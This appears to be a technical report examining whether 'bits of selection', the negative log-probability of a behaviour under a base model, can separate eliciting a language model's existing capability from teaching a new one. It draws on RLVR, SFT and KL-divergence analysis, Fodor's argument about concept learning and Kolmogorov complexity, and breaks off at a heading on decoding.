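# Whether bits of selection can separate elicitation from learning a new capability

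## What is a bit of selection, and what is the dispute about?

Given a prompt, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text (pre-training), then train it further to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code (post-training). Post-training often produces large gains, and researchers disagree about what those gains consist of. Some hold that it mostly brings out capabilities the model already has in some usable sense, which they call elicitation. Others hold that it can also teach the model to do things it could not do before.

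A bit of selection is a unit for measuring how far a model was from a behaviour before training. If the model already gave the behaviour some probability, however small, we can describe any later gain as selecting that behaviour from the alternatives, and count how much selection it took. It is harder to say whether that count can also distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching one.

In this report, the base model is the model before the training whose effect is in question, so it may already have been through several rounds of other training. A policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is a model treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. A behaviour is a set of outputs that count as the same success, such as all correct solutions to one problem. It is defined as a set because a model that solves a problem nine times in ten may still have almost no chance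 of writing any particular long solution word for word.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example answers and adjust the model until it gives them high probability. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own attempts. A program checks each attempt, by comparing the final answer with a key or by running tests on code, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RLVR this way. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that SFT on solutions from a stronger model can introduce behaviour the base model would hardly ever have produced, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the base model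 may only make its rare successes common. They therefore reject the view that SFT is copying and RLVR is discovery.

### A clear case on each side

Elicitation is easiest to recognise where training changes only the form of an answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared released base models with their RLVR-trained successors on multiple-choice questions outside the domain of the training rewards. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model ended with the letter B inside a typeset box. Both answers are right, but a scoring program that looks only in the box marks the base model wrong. Over 500 questions from the same benchmark, that program measures a gain of 30.6 percentage points from training, while one that also accepts answers stated outside the box measures a gain of 9.8 points on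 the same outputs. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain measured by such public scoring programs disappeared when Lyu re-read the outputs.

On a pair with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain came from format. Yet that larger base model shows most clearly what a format request does. It put 1.1% of its answers in a box when the prompt didn't ask for one, and 99.2% when it did. Without the request, a program that looks only in the box finds an answer in at most 3% of the outputs, so it scores the model near zero whatever the model answered. Adding one sentence to the prompt fixes this, and few people would say that the sentence taught the model any science. Training on format alone can also raise mathematics scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports an improvement of about 29% on the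 MATH500 benchmark from a reward that required only a readable final answer, right or wrong. A reward for correct answers produced a larger improvement.

The clearest case of teaching is fine-tuning a model on a fact that was absent from its pre-training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when a model is fine-tuned on the attributes of new individuals, it learns them slowly, while its performance on the individuals in its pre-training data drops fast. No instruction about format could have elicited the new attributes. Researchers can check that facts are new by testing models before fine-tuning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), six base models answered 1,000 sampled questions on each of two collections of facts and got between 3.8% and 6.0% right, and the larger models did no better than the smaller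 ones. However, fine-tuning on facts does not always teach new ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning may mostly have trained models to retrieve what they had already stored during pre-training.

The dispute is about the cases in between, especially mathematics and programming after RLVR. Yue and colleagues found that base models, given enough attempts at each problem, matched and then outperformed their RLVR-trained successors. They conclude that the base models were already capable of the trained models' reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that RLVR can combine sub-tasks the model already solves into lines of reasoning that the base model lacked. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, finds evidence for both views and argues that the answer depends on the state of the particular base model. Qu also points out that experiments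 cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, because they use a finite number of samples.

The question matters partly for safety. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with little data and computing power may be able to elicit a latent capability, whereas having to teach a missing one is a higher and more predictable barrier. Testing a model before fine-tuning may not distinguish the two cases, because the model can get the same score in both.

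### Counting in bits

Let p be the probability that the base model shows the behaviour in one attempt at a given prompt. The bits of selection are

b = −log₂ p.

A behaviour that appears every time stands at 0 bits, one that appears half the time at 1 bit, and each further halving of p adds a bit. The same expression has a long history in information theory as a code length. As Donoway and colleagues explain, it is the number of bits one needs to write down an outcome in a code based on the model's predictions, so expected outcomes are short and surprising ones long. (Their own measure builds on this to count a different thing, the information that training puts into the model.)

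Take a problem that the base model solves with probability 1/1024. Since 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, b is 10 bits. If the attempts are independent, the first success takes 1,024 attempts on average. Experimenters more often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The formula raises the chance that a single attempt fails to the power k and subtracts the result from one. With p = 1/1024 and k = 1,024, it gives about 63%, so more than a third of such runs produce no success. A 95% chance of success takes about 3,070 attempts. For any small p, the chance of at least one success in 1/p attempts is close to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so one can treat a budget of k attempts as covering problems that need up to roughly log₂ k bits. Yue and colleagues treat 128 and 1,024 attempts as realistic budgets, which correspond to 7 and 10 bits. At 128 attempts,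 the example problem would yield a success only about 12% of the time. However, published pass@k figures are averages over benchmarks whose problems have very different values of p, so a single figure does not translate into a single number of bits.

### What it costs to move the model

Bits of selection describe the base model alone. To say how far training has moved the model one has to compare two distributions, and the usual comparison is the KL divergence, which takes its name from the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. For a trained policy q and a base model p₀, at a fixed prompt, it is

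D(q‖p₀) = Σ q(y) log₂ [q(y)/p₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all outputs y. One draws outputs from the trained policy, notes the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of each, and averages the logarithms of these factors. The result is zero only when the two distributions agree. Many reinforcement learning recipes subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward in order to keep the model near its starting point.

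Suppose someone samples from the base model on the example problem and discards every failure. The remaining outputs keep their relative odds, but each becomes 1/p times as probable. This factor is the same for all of them, so its average logarithm is −log₂ p, which is exactly 10 bits. Bits of selection are therefore the distance from the base model to a version of itself that always succeeds and is otherwise unchanged.

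Partial success requires much less KL divergence. Suppose training raises the success rate from 1/1024 to one half. The smallest change that achieves this multiplies the probability of every successful output by 512 and that of every failure by about one half. Half of the trained model's outputs then contribute 9 bits each and the other half about −1 bit each, for an average of 4.0 bits. This is the minimum because of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses for related bounds. The theorem implies that sorting outputs into coarser groups can never increase the KL divergence, so the divergence calculated from just "success" and "failure" is a lower bound on the divergence calculated from any finer grouping. Actual training will usually exceed this minimum, since it also changes style,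 length and much else. By the same arithmetic, a success rate of 90% requires at least 8.5 bits and one of 99% at least 9.8. These figures are different from the change in b. When the success rate rises from 1/1024 to one half, b falls by nine bits, from 10 to 1, while the policy as a whole may have moved by only four.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, performs selection without any training. Many papers state that the resulting policy has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper bound and that the true figure can be far lower. The formula uses natural logarithms, so it gives nats, which are divided by 0.693 to get bits. For n = 1,024 the bound is 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits. In the example, if the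 score is pass or fail and ties are broken at random, best-of-1,024 succeeds 63% of the time and its divergence from the base model is only about 5.4 bits. Beirami and colleagues give a more extreme case, with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence then never exceeds one bit, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

### An older measure of the same thing

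Scoring success in bits predates today's language models. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a general measure of optimisation in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure ranks all possible outcomes by preference, then takes the base-2 logarithm of one over the share that rank at least as high as the outcome achieved. If 1/1024 of outcomes rank that high, the result represents 10 bits of optimisation power. Calculating the share requires some way of weighting the outcomes. If there are finitely many, they can simply be counted, but more generally Yudkowsky asks for a prior measure that gives their probabilities in the absence of optimisation.

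Bits of selection are a special case of this scheme in which the outcomes are the model's possible outputs, all successes rank equally and above all failures, and the base model is the prior measure. When the model succeeds, the share of outcomes at least as good is p, so the optimisation power is log₂(1/p), which is b. Some critics objected under the original post that optimisation power doesn't account for how many trials the search needed, and any flaws in it also apply to bits of selection.

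Pre-training the base model has already removed nearly all of the improbability of an acceptable answer, and bits of selection count only what is left. If all strings of tokens were equally likely, hitting one particular answer of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) tokens, would take 1,700 bits. Even if an enormous number of wordings were acceptable, the figure would remain far above 10. Yudkowsky similarly observed that people take for granted whatever comes easily to them and give credit only for the improbability that remains.

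By this measure, a model that "has" a capability and one that "lacks" it may differ only in the size of p. The definition doesn't specify whether the line between them should fall at 5 bits, 10 or 50. The same number of bits also may not mean the same thing in different cases. Suppose a fact has 1,024 equally likely values and the model has no information about which is true. Its guess will be right once in 1,024 attempts on average, which corresponds to 10 bits. The example problem is also at 10 bits, but there the model can occasionally produce a full and valid solution. This leaves open where the line should fall and whether the number of bits measures the right thing.

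## If every behaviour already has some probability, is all learning selection?

The case for drawing the line in bits runs in four steps:

1. A language model gives every finite output some probability above zero.
2. Training only changes those probabilities.
3. So all learning is selection among outputs that the model could already produce.
4. So any line between elicitation and learning a new capability is a threshold on how improbable the behaviour was, in bits.

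The first two steps are close to true. The third has two meanings, and the first two steps support only the weaker one. The fourth follows only with a further assumption, which is doubtful.

### Does every output have some probability?

Before each token, the network computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

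P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the score of token i. If the scores are finite, every exponential is above zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. The probability of a finite text is a product of finitely many such numbers, so it is above zero too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, give the conditions for this: finite scores, no mask on any token, and a text that the rules of generation permit. The set of all outputs with a probability above zero is the model's formal support.

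In practice, the program that samples from the model often breaks these conditions. Top-p sampling, a common method, keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability and discards the rest. Wu and colleagues set the share at 95% in one of their analyses. Suppose a solution depends on a token with a probability of 3%, at a point where another token has 96%. The 96% token alone exceeds the share, so the program discards the 3% token. Selecting the 3% token takes about 5 bits under the model's own probabilities, but no number of attempts will produce it under top-p sampling. Other programs mask certain tokens, for instance to ensure the output is a valid data file. Most also stop at a maximum length (32,768 tokens in the same analysis), which rules out every longer text.

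Rounding also produces zeros. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest number above zero is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest one gets a probability of exactly zero. In 16-bit half precision, a gap of about 17 is enough. A program that works with logarithms can still calculate how many bits it would take to select such a token, even though sampling from the rounded probabilities will never produce it.

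None of these zeros is a plausible boundary for a capability, because they depend on the software around the model. Raising the top-p setting from 95% to 100% brings back every token that truncation had excluded, and nobody would call this teaching. Wu and colleagues therefore include the decoding settings in their definition of which questions a model can solve.

The first step of the argument therefore holds with small corrections, but we learn very little from it about any particular model. If a model picks each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, a given text of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so selecting it takes about 1,661 bits. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point number can't represent a value that small. A machine that had made a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have made about 2⁸⁸ attempts by now, equivalent to about 88 bits of selection.

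An untrained network is in roughly this position. Its scores are finite, so its formal support already contains correct proofs of theorems that nobody has proved yet. If formal support were enough for a capability, pre-training would not teach a model anything either, and all machine learning would count as elicitation. Wu and colleagues doubt that RLVR could unlock advanced reasoning in just any model, and give GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as their example. Yet GPT-2 has the same formal support as any other model with its vocabulary and length limit.

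Experiments can't measure small enough probabilities to help. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails a problem in all of 8,192 independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its chance of success is below about 0.00037. Selecting the behaviour would then take at least 11.4 bits, but the same failures are consistent with 12 bits or 1,661.

### What does training do to the probabilities?

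The second step is true almost by definition. A policy is a set of probabilities, so any change to the policy is a change to probabilities. Training changes the network's weights, which in turn changes the probabilities. But proponents of the argument can point to a more substantial result about reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence.

Such training looks for the policy q that maximises

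J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β D(q‖p₀).

The first term is the average reward r of outputs drawn from q. The second is the KL divergence from the base model p₀, here in natural logarithms, multiplied by a positive number β that sets how expensive it is to move away. To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

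r(y) = β log[q*(y)/p₀(y)] + β log Z.

Now substitute this expression for r into J. The terms in p₀ cancel, leaving

J(q) = β log Z − β D(q‖q*).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique optimum. It is the base model with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential factor for its reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for whole sequences of an agent's states, and Li and Liu derive the formula using Lagrange multipliers instead.

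The factor can be very large. For the problem that the base model solves once in 1,024 attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the optimal policy succeeds 0.27% of the time at β = 1, 12.7% at β = 0.2 and 95.6% at β = 0.1. Li and Liu point out that a rare behaviour overtakes a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of the common behaviour's original probability to the rare one's. A modest change in the settings can therefore make it look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared.

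Here the base model's probabilities limit what training can achieve. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum can't multiply the probability of any output by more than exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, this is a gain of at most 14.4 bits. A behaviour that starts at 30 bits would still be at 15.6 bits or more after perfect optimisation, which is at best about one success in 49,000 attempts. If all post-training worked like this, there would be a good case for counting in bits.

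Wu and colleagues prove a stronger result for pass/fail rewards. The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so it leaves the formal support and the relative probabilities of correct outputs unchanged. If training did this on every problem, pass@k could not fall for any k. But pass@k did fall at large k for the models that Yue and colleagues compared, so RLVR can't have reweighted outputs this way on every test problem.

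Real training departs from the formula for several reasons. Korbak and colleagues note that q* may lie outside the distributions the network can represent, in which case training can only approximate it. Wu and colleagues observe that the KL penalty is also optional. Without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs and no longer depends on p₀. If the reward is pass or fail, every distribution over passing outputs is equally good, and the base model influences the result only through the attempts it makes during training.

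Supervised fine-tuning departs further from selection. Korbak and colleagues explain that it minimises a KL divergence from the distribution of example answers to the model. Its ideal endpoint is a policy that matches the examples, whatever the base model was like.

### Turning the formula round

Li and Liu nevertheless bring SFT under the same heading, by running the derivation backwards. Instead of asking which policy a given reward produces, they ask which reward would have produced a given policy. The rearranged equation already contains the answer. For any base model p₀ and any target q, both with full formal support, the reward

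r(y) = β log[q(y)/p₀(y)] + constant

makes q the optimum. Li and Liu apply this to the distribution of example answers (and work with an "energy", which is a reward with the sign reversed). They caution that SFT doesn't actually construct this quantity or use it.

Any full-support policy can be written as a reweighting of any other, so the fact that this is possible gives no information about a particular pair. Let p₀ be an untrained network and q a finished assistant that can prove theorems and write Portuguese. Then q is a reweighting of p₀, and there is a reward function for which q is exactly optimal. But writing down that reward function would require knowing the finished assistant's probability for every possible text.

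Suppose somebody drew a ten-digit number at random this morning, and the base model considers all ten billion possibilities equally likely. Stating the right one takes 33.2 bits. For a policy that states it 99% of the time, the formula gives a reward of about 23.0β for the right number and about −4.6β for every other. Only someone who already knew the number could have written this reward function. The base model gave the number some probability, as it did every other ten-digit number, but the information about which one to state came entirely from the reward.

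The claim that "training only reweights the base model" is substantive if we fix in advance which rewards are allowed. With a pass/fail reward and a stated β, it implies that improvement has a limit and that the relative probabilities of correct answers stay the same, and either implication could turn out to be false. If any reward is allowed, the claim is true of every possible change.

In the same formula, the energy for an answer in the training examples diverges as p₀(y) approaches zero, and Li and Liu take this singularity to mark the boundary between elicitation and creation. A softmax with finite scores never assigns zero probability, so it never reaches that boundary. At 1,661 bits, the required reward is 1,151β above that of an output whose probability stays the same, which is large but finite. Li and Liu say that strict mathematical support is too weak for analysing capabilities,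 so they replace it with accessible support, the behaviours that a model can produce within practical budgets.

### Two meanings of selection

Step 3, the claim that all learning is selection among what was already there, has two readings. The first is that one can write the trained policy as a reweighting of the base model, which is true but uninformative, as the inversion shows. The second is that the model produced candidates during training and the training process selected the good ones. This is a substantive claim, and it is false for some kinds of training.

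Best-of-n sampling is selection, and so is keeping only a model's successes. Selection also fairly describes how RLVR treats its training problems, although after the first update the attempts come from a changed model.

SFT on solutions that people wrote is not selection, because the base model didn't produce those solutions and might not have produced any of them in the lifetime of the universe. The training updates also differ. SFT raises the score of the next token in the example with a strength of 1 minus that token's current probability. For a token at one in 100,000, the strength is 0.99999, so SFT pushes hardest on the tokens the model was least likely to produce. In reward training, the average update weights each output by the probability that the model samples it. A 100-token text at 1,661 bits contributes nothing to reward training, since the model will never write it and the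 checker will never score it, though SFT can use the same text as an ordinary training example.

Whether training is selection depends on where the candidates come from, which can't be inferred from the name of the training method. Li and Liu point out that developers can apply the supervised loss to a model's own attempts after a checker has filtered them, in which case SFT is selection in the full sense. Conversely, reinforcement learning can bring in outside material when the model uses tools or acts in an environment that returns information it didn't have.

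Even RLVR only partly fits the process reading, because researchers usually measure its gains on problems outside the training set. During training, the model produced no candidates for those problems, so the checker had none to pick from. The improvement carries over because the model uses the same weights for the training problems and the new ones. The theorem of Wu and colleagues doesn't cover this, since it treats each question separately. Saying that "the model selected from what it had" doesn't explain how a change to the weights made on some problems improved its answers to others.

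The argument seems convincing because it switches between the two readings. The premises about softmax and probabilities show only that a reweighting exists mathematically. The conclusion that training adds nothing new sounds plausible only if we picture the model generating candidates and a trainer choosing among them. Still, SFT on outside examples need not teach a capability. Examples written by people may only show the model that it should put its answers in a box. Knowing where the candidates came from is therefore not enough to tell whether a training run taught a capability or elicited one.

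### Does the line have to be a threshold?

On the harmless reading of step 3, every behaviour takes some number of bits to select, and training lowers that number. The conclusion in step 4, that any line between elicitation and teaching must be a particular number of bits, follows only if we also assume that nothing except the behaviour's probability under the base model could distinguish the two.

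Nothing so far supports the premise that a threshold on bits separates elicitation from learning. Any two towns are a finite distance apart, but it doesn't follow that a national border is a threshold on distance. Likewise, two behaviours that both require 20 bits of selection may differ in whether training supplied the missing content or the model already had it. They may also differ in how the network computes the answer, or in whether training changed that computation.

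The premise is easier to defend when the weights and training data are unavailable, because output probabilities are then the only evidence. Even then, an observer has much more to work with than the probability of one behaviour. An observer can tell a lucky guess at 10 bits from an occasional valid solution at 10 bits by reading the wrong answers, rephrasing the question, or trying related problems. The line between elicitation and learning could depend on any of these. Whether it should is a separate question, and a threshold on bits might still be the most useful line for some purposes, but the four steps don't show that it is the only one available.

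### Fodor's argument about concepts

Cognitive scientists have debated an argument of the same form for half a century. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and in later work that people can't learn concepts in the way psychologists suppose. *Fodor on Concepts* (2013), a post on a linguistics blog, defends him with an example. An experimenter shows someone a series of cards, some of which are "miv". The subject gets a biscuit for identifying them correctly and a shock for a mistake. The subject forms hypotheses such as "a card is miv if it is red and round", and the biscuits and shocks confirm or refute them. But to form that hypothesis, the subject must already be able to think of things as red and round, so the experiment teaches them what the word applies to without giving them the concept.

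The general argument starts from the claim that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it. The learner can't test a hypothesis without being able to express it, which requires the concept or the parts to build it from. So the learner had the concept before learning began. Fodor said that psychologists study "belief fixation", since evidence only changes how strongly the learner believes hypotheses that were already available. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) give the probabilistic version in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, where they write that inference shifts belief among hypotheses but can't change the support of the distribution. They add that the same holds for neural networks, where the architecture fixes in advance every setting the weights could take.

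Fodor's point applies directly to KL-regularised reward training of language models if Korbak and colleagues are right that such training is Bayesian inference with the base model as its prior. The optimal policy multiplies each output's prior probability by a positive factor, so an output with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero and every other output stays above zero.

Rule and Piantadosi recount how Fodor's conclusions became more extreme over time. In 1975 he argued mainly that nobody can learn a language with more expressive power than one they already have. By 1981 he was arguing that most words express concepts that can't be defined in simpler terms, so these concepts, including that of a carburettor, must be innate. In 2008 he extended the claim to compound concepts such as "green or triangular". The 1981 version still allowed for learning compounds. If a compound is at first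 available only as a hypothesis, and the rest of the mind can't use it for reasoning, memory or perception, then making it generally available could count as learning it. Every output of a language model is a compound of tokens, so the 1981 version is the closest to the case of models.

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, bases a general reply on a similar distinction. The latent hypothesis space contains everything a learner can represent, while the explicit hypothesis space contains only what the learner is actually considering. Perfors compares the learner to an English typewriter with unlimited paper, which could produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. People can read, edit or burn a document only after someone has typed it. On this account, learning moves hypotheses from the latent space into the explicit one and tests them there, without ever adding anything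 to the latent space.

Perfors also argues that nothing could meet a stricter standard, which would require learning to add new hypotheses to the latent space. An explanation of how a process did this would have to give its rules, and those rules would define a larger space of everything the process could add. The supposedly new hypotheses would already be latent in that larger space. The only exception would be hypotheses that appeared at random, with no explanation. Perfors concludes that Fodor's point is "true but trivial", because every concept is innate if "innate" means only that the brain can represent it.

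Defenders of Fodor have not accepted that this solves the problem. *Fodor on Concepts* treats the first half of his argument as beyond dispute, because there is "no induction without a hypothesis space", and asks critics to show instead that most words have definitions. Georges Rey, a philosopher who defends a form of nativism, replied in 2014 to a theory of how children acquire the concept of number. According to Rule and Piantadosi, he granted that such learning can increase a mind's functioning expressive power (what it can put to use) but denied that it increases semantic expressive power (what the mind could express at all).

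This rejoinder is consistent, but it defends a claim that Perfors had already conceded, that the latent space doesn't grow. They disagree over whether this shows that nobody learns anything, and Rey's distinction gives no reason to think it does. A commenter under the blog post pointed out that if "innate" means only "representable", then calling the concept of a carburettor innate just means that a human brain can represent it and a cat's brain can't.

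Rule and Piantadosi go further and argue that human minds are Turing-universal, which means they could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If concepts are computations, such a mind has no expressive power left to gain, so learning a concept can't mean gaining expressive power. This argument treats the mind as a computer, which not everyone accepts, but its counterpart for language models doesn't need that assumption. A softmax model already gives every permitted text some probability, so its formal support can't grow. The first step of the argument about bits is therefore best read as a reason not to define new capabilities by formal support, rather than as a reason to think there are none.

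### What carries over to language models

Fodor's requirement that a learner must already be able to express what it tests has a close counterpart in reward training, where the model must write an answer before the checker can reward it. SFT on outside examples has no close counterpart, because the model is given the complete text and doesn't need to have proposed it. Fodor would say that even a person who learns a word by being told its meaning must be able to understand the explanation, whereas a model in SFT only needs a vocabulary that can spell the text.

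Rule and Piantadosi describe another way to gain new concepts, which applies less well to language models. Real minds have limited memory. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't express a concept that needs six until it groups them into two chunks of three and names each chunk. The concept then needs only two symbols, so learning has expanded what the mind can express. Post-training normally leaves a language model's vocabulary and length limit unchanged, so the set of texts it can write doesn't grow in this way. Something similar might happen inside the network, which can do only a limited amount of computation per token, but the output probabilities would not show this directly.

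The most useful idea from the older debate is the distinction between latent and explicit hypothesis spaces, but it needs a definition for models. Formal support corresponds to the latent space, and it is not obvious what corresponds to the explicit one. For Perfors, a hypothesis is explicit when the learner can use it, by comparing it with others, testing it and drawing inferences from it. Explicitness in this sense is not defined by a probability. But Perfors also says that a learner has more built in when its prior strongly favours one hypothesis than when it spreads belief evenly over many, and bits could measure that difference of degree.

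Rule and Piantadosi attribute another proposal to the philosopher Michael Deigan, that a learner counts as having a hypothesis only once it can reliably call that hypothesis up. A learner that generates hypotheses at random may not come across the same one again for a very long time, so it doesn't yet have that hypothesis. By this standard, a base model that solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts lacks the solution, and training that makes it succeed every time has given it something new. Yue and colleagues, who regard 1,024 as a realistic number of attempts to allow, would say the same training brought out what the base model could already do. Both standards are thresholds on the probability of success, and they are about ten bits apart.

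## How far does the count depend on choices made by the person counting?

A threshold on bits makes sense only if each behaviour has a definite number of bits. The formula b = −log₂ p gives one only after someone has defined p by choosing a starting distribution, a prompt, a way of sampling, and a criterion for success. Changing any one of these can move the count by more than ten bits.

### The starting distribution

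Suppose a pretrained model recites the first 1,000 decimal digits of π half the time. Selecting for this behaviour takes 1 bit when starting from that model, but other starting points give very different counts.

| Starting distribution | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model | −log₂ ½ | 1 |
| Random programs, in a language with a built-in command for π | 10 characters × 8 bits | 80 |
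| Random programs, in an ordinary language | 100 characters × 8 bits | 800 |
| Uniformly random digits | 1,000 digits × 3.32 bits | 3,322 |
| Uniformly random tokens | 334 tokens × 17 bits | 5,678 |

The last row, which also roughly applies to an untrained network, assumes a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens that stores digits in groups of three. With one digit per token, the count would be 17,000 bits.

"Starting from random weights" can also mean asking how often randomly drawn weights would produce a network that recites the digits. Nobody knows that probability. If a network has 7 billion 16-bit weights, each bit is set by a coin flip, and at least one setting recites the digits, the count is at most 112 billion bits.

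The two rows about random programs use a universal prior, which gives each output the probability that a general-purpose computer would print it when running a random string of bits as its program. An output that some n-bit program prints gets a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ, so a long but regular output can need few bits of selection. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the standard approximation m(x) ≈ 2^(−K(x)), where m(x) is the prior probability of x and K(x) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it.

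The base model is the natural default, but the person counting still has to say which training run it precedes. A behaviour might take 30 bits to select from the pretrained model but only 3 bits after supervised fine-tuning. If the threshold for a new capability is 10 bits, the reinforcement learning that follows only elicits the behaviour, while post-training as a whole teaches it. Both claims can be true, but only if the person counting states the starting model for each.

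### Why the invariance theorem does not rescue a fixed threshold

A universal prior looks attractive because it doesn't depend on any model's history. It does depend on the choice of computer, or equivalently of programming language, and the usual reply is that this choice hardly matters. The invariance theorem says that for any two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every output x,

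|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

If we write an interpreter for V's language in U's language, any program for V runs on U with the interpreter placed in front of it. K_U(x) therefore exceeds K_V(x) by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument holds with U and V swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where a single constant bounds the difference for all strings.

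The theorem is useful for strings so long that the constant c becomes negligible, and a threshold of 10 or 50 bits is far too small for that. If the interpreter takes 10,000 characters, c is 80,000 bits. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the theorem's discoverers, supposed that reasonable machines would give estimates that agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. Even a difference of hundreds of bits would be much larger than the threshold. The two languages in the table differ by 720 bits, which is an unremarkable constant for the theorem but corresponds to a factor of 2⁷²⁰ in probability.

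The person counting can also choose a machine that gives the result they want. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a machine that behaves just like an existing one, except that a certain very short program makes it run a long program that prints some chosen string. A shortcut like this can bring any behaviour below any reasonable threshold. The order of two behaviours can also change, since one machine may have a shortcut for the first and another machine a shortcut for the second. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. No universal machine is the natural default, so whether a behaviour falls below a fixed threshold on a universal prior depends on somebody's choice of language.

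### The prompt

In Lyu's larger base model, the sentence asking for a boxed answer reduced the selection needed to get one from 6.5 bits to about 0.01. Worked examples are harder to classify than this format request.

Suppose a problem takes 10 bits when the prompt contains only the question, and 2 bits when it also contains five worked examples. One person may say that the behaviour was at 2 bits all along and the bare question was a poor test. Another may say that the examples supplied the missing 8 bits and should be included in the count. The total then depends on how the examples are counted. If they run to 2,000 characters and the base model predicts them at 1 bit per character, counting them in full adds 2,000 bits, for a total of 2,002, though most of those bits specify the particular numbers and wording. If the experimenter tried 64 prompts and kept the best, one could instead count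 only that choice, which adds log₂ 64 = 6 bits, for a total of 8.

Counting all the bits needed to select a helpful opening can make success with help look harder than success without it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the opening was a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the model's RL-trained counterpart. Without help, the base model opened this way about 14% of the time, so selecting the opening takes 2.8 bits. The probability of opening this way and then succeeding is roughly 0.14 × 0.78, which corresponds to 3.2 bits. Succeeding by any route without help takes only about 1.25 bits. The count for the assisted success is higher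 because it covers only one particular route. These figures are rough because they come from averages over 500 problems.

The choice of opening, on the other hand, involved very little selection. Wang and colleagues picked it from 20 candidates, which is at most 4.3 bits, without using reference answers, and used the same opening for every problem. Four bits can't contain the answers to 500 problems, so the content of those answers came from the model. This suggests a default of allowing any text that stays the same for the whole benchmark, provided it is reported. A prompt written for one problem may give away the solution, and at the extreme it includes the answer and the count drops to nearly zero. The default is only a partial solution, because a fixed set of worked examples may still teach a method that works on every problem.

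A second experiment in the same paper shows how much the count can depend on such text. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of late-stage pre-training data and trained Olmo on the result. The probability of "Okay" after the full stop and blank line fell from 0.15 to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which raised the count from 2.7 bits to 20.9. When they supplied "Okay" themselves, the model still scored 38.3%. Supplying "Chicken" instead gave 37.2%, against 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. Changing one word in the data therefore added 18 bits to the selection needed to produce the old opening, but left the model's performance after that opening largely intact.

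Cues of this kind don't always have such a large effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, made the smaller model Qwen3-4B-Base begin its answers with "Alright" on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the 19.3% that the RL-trained model reached.

### Decoding

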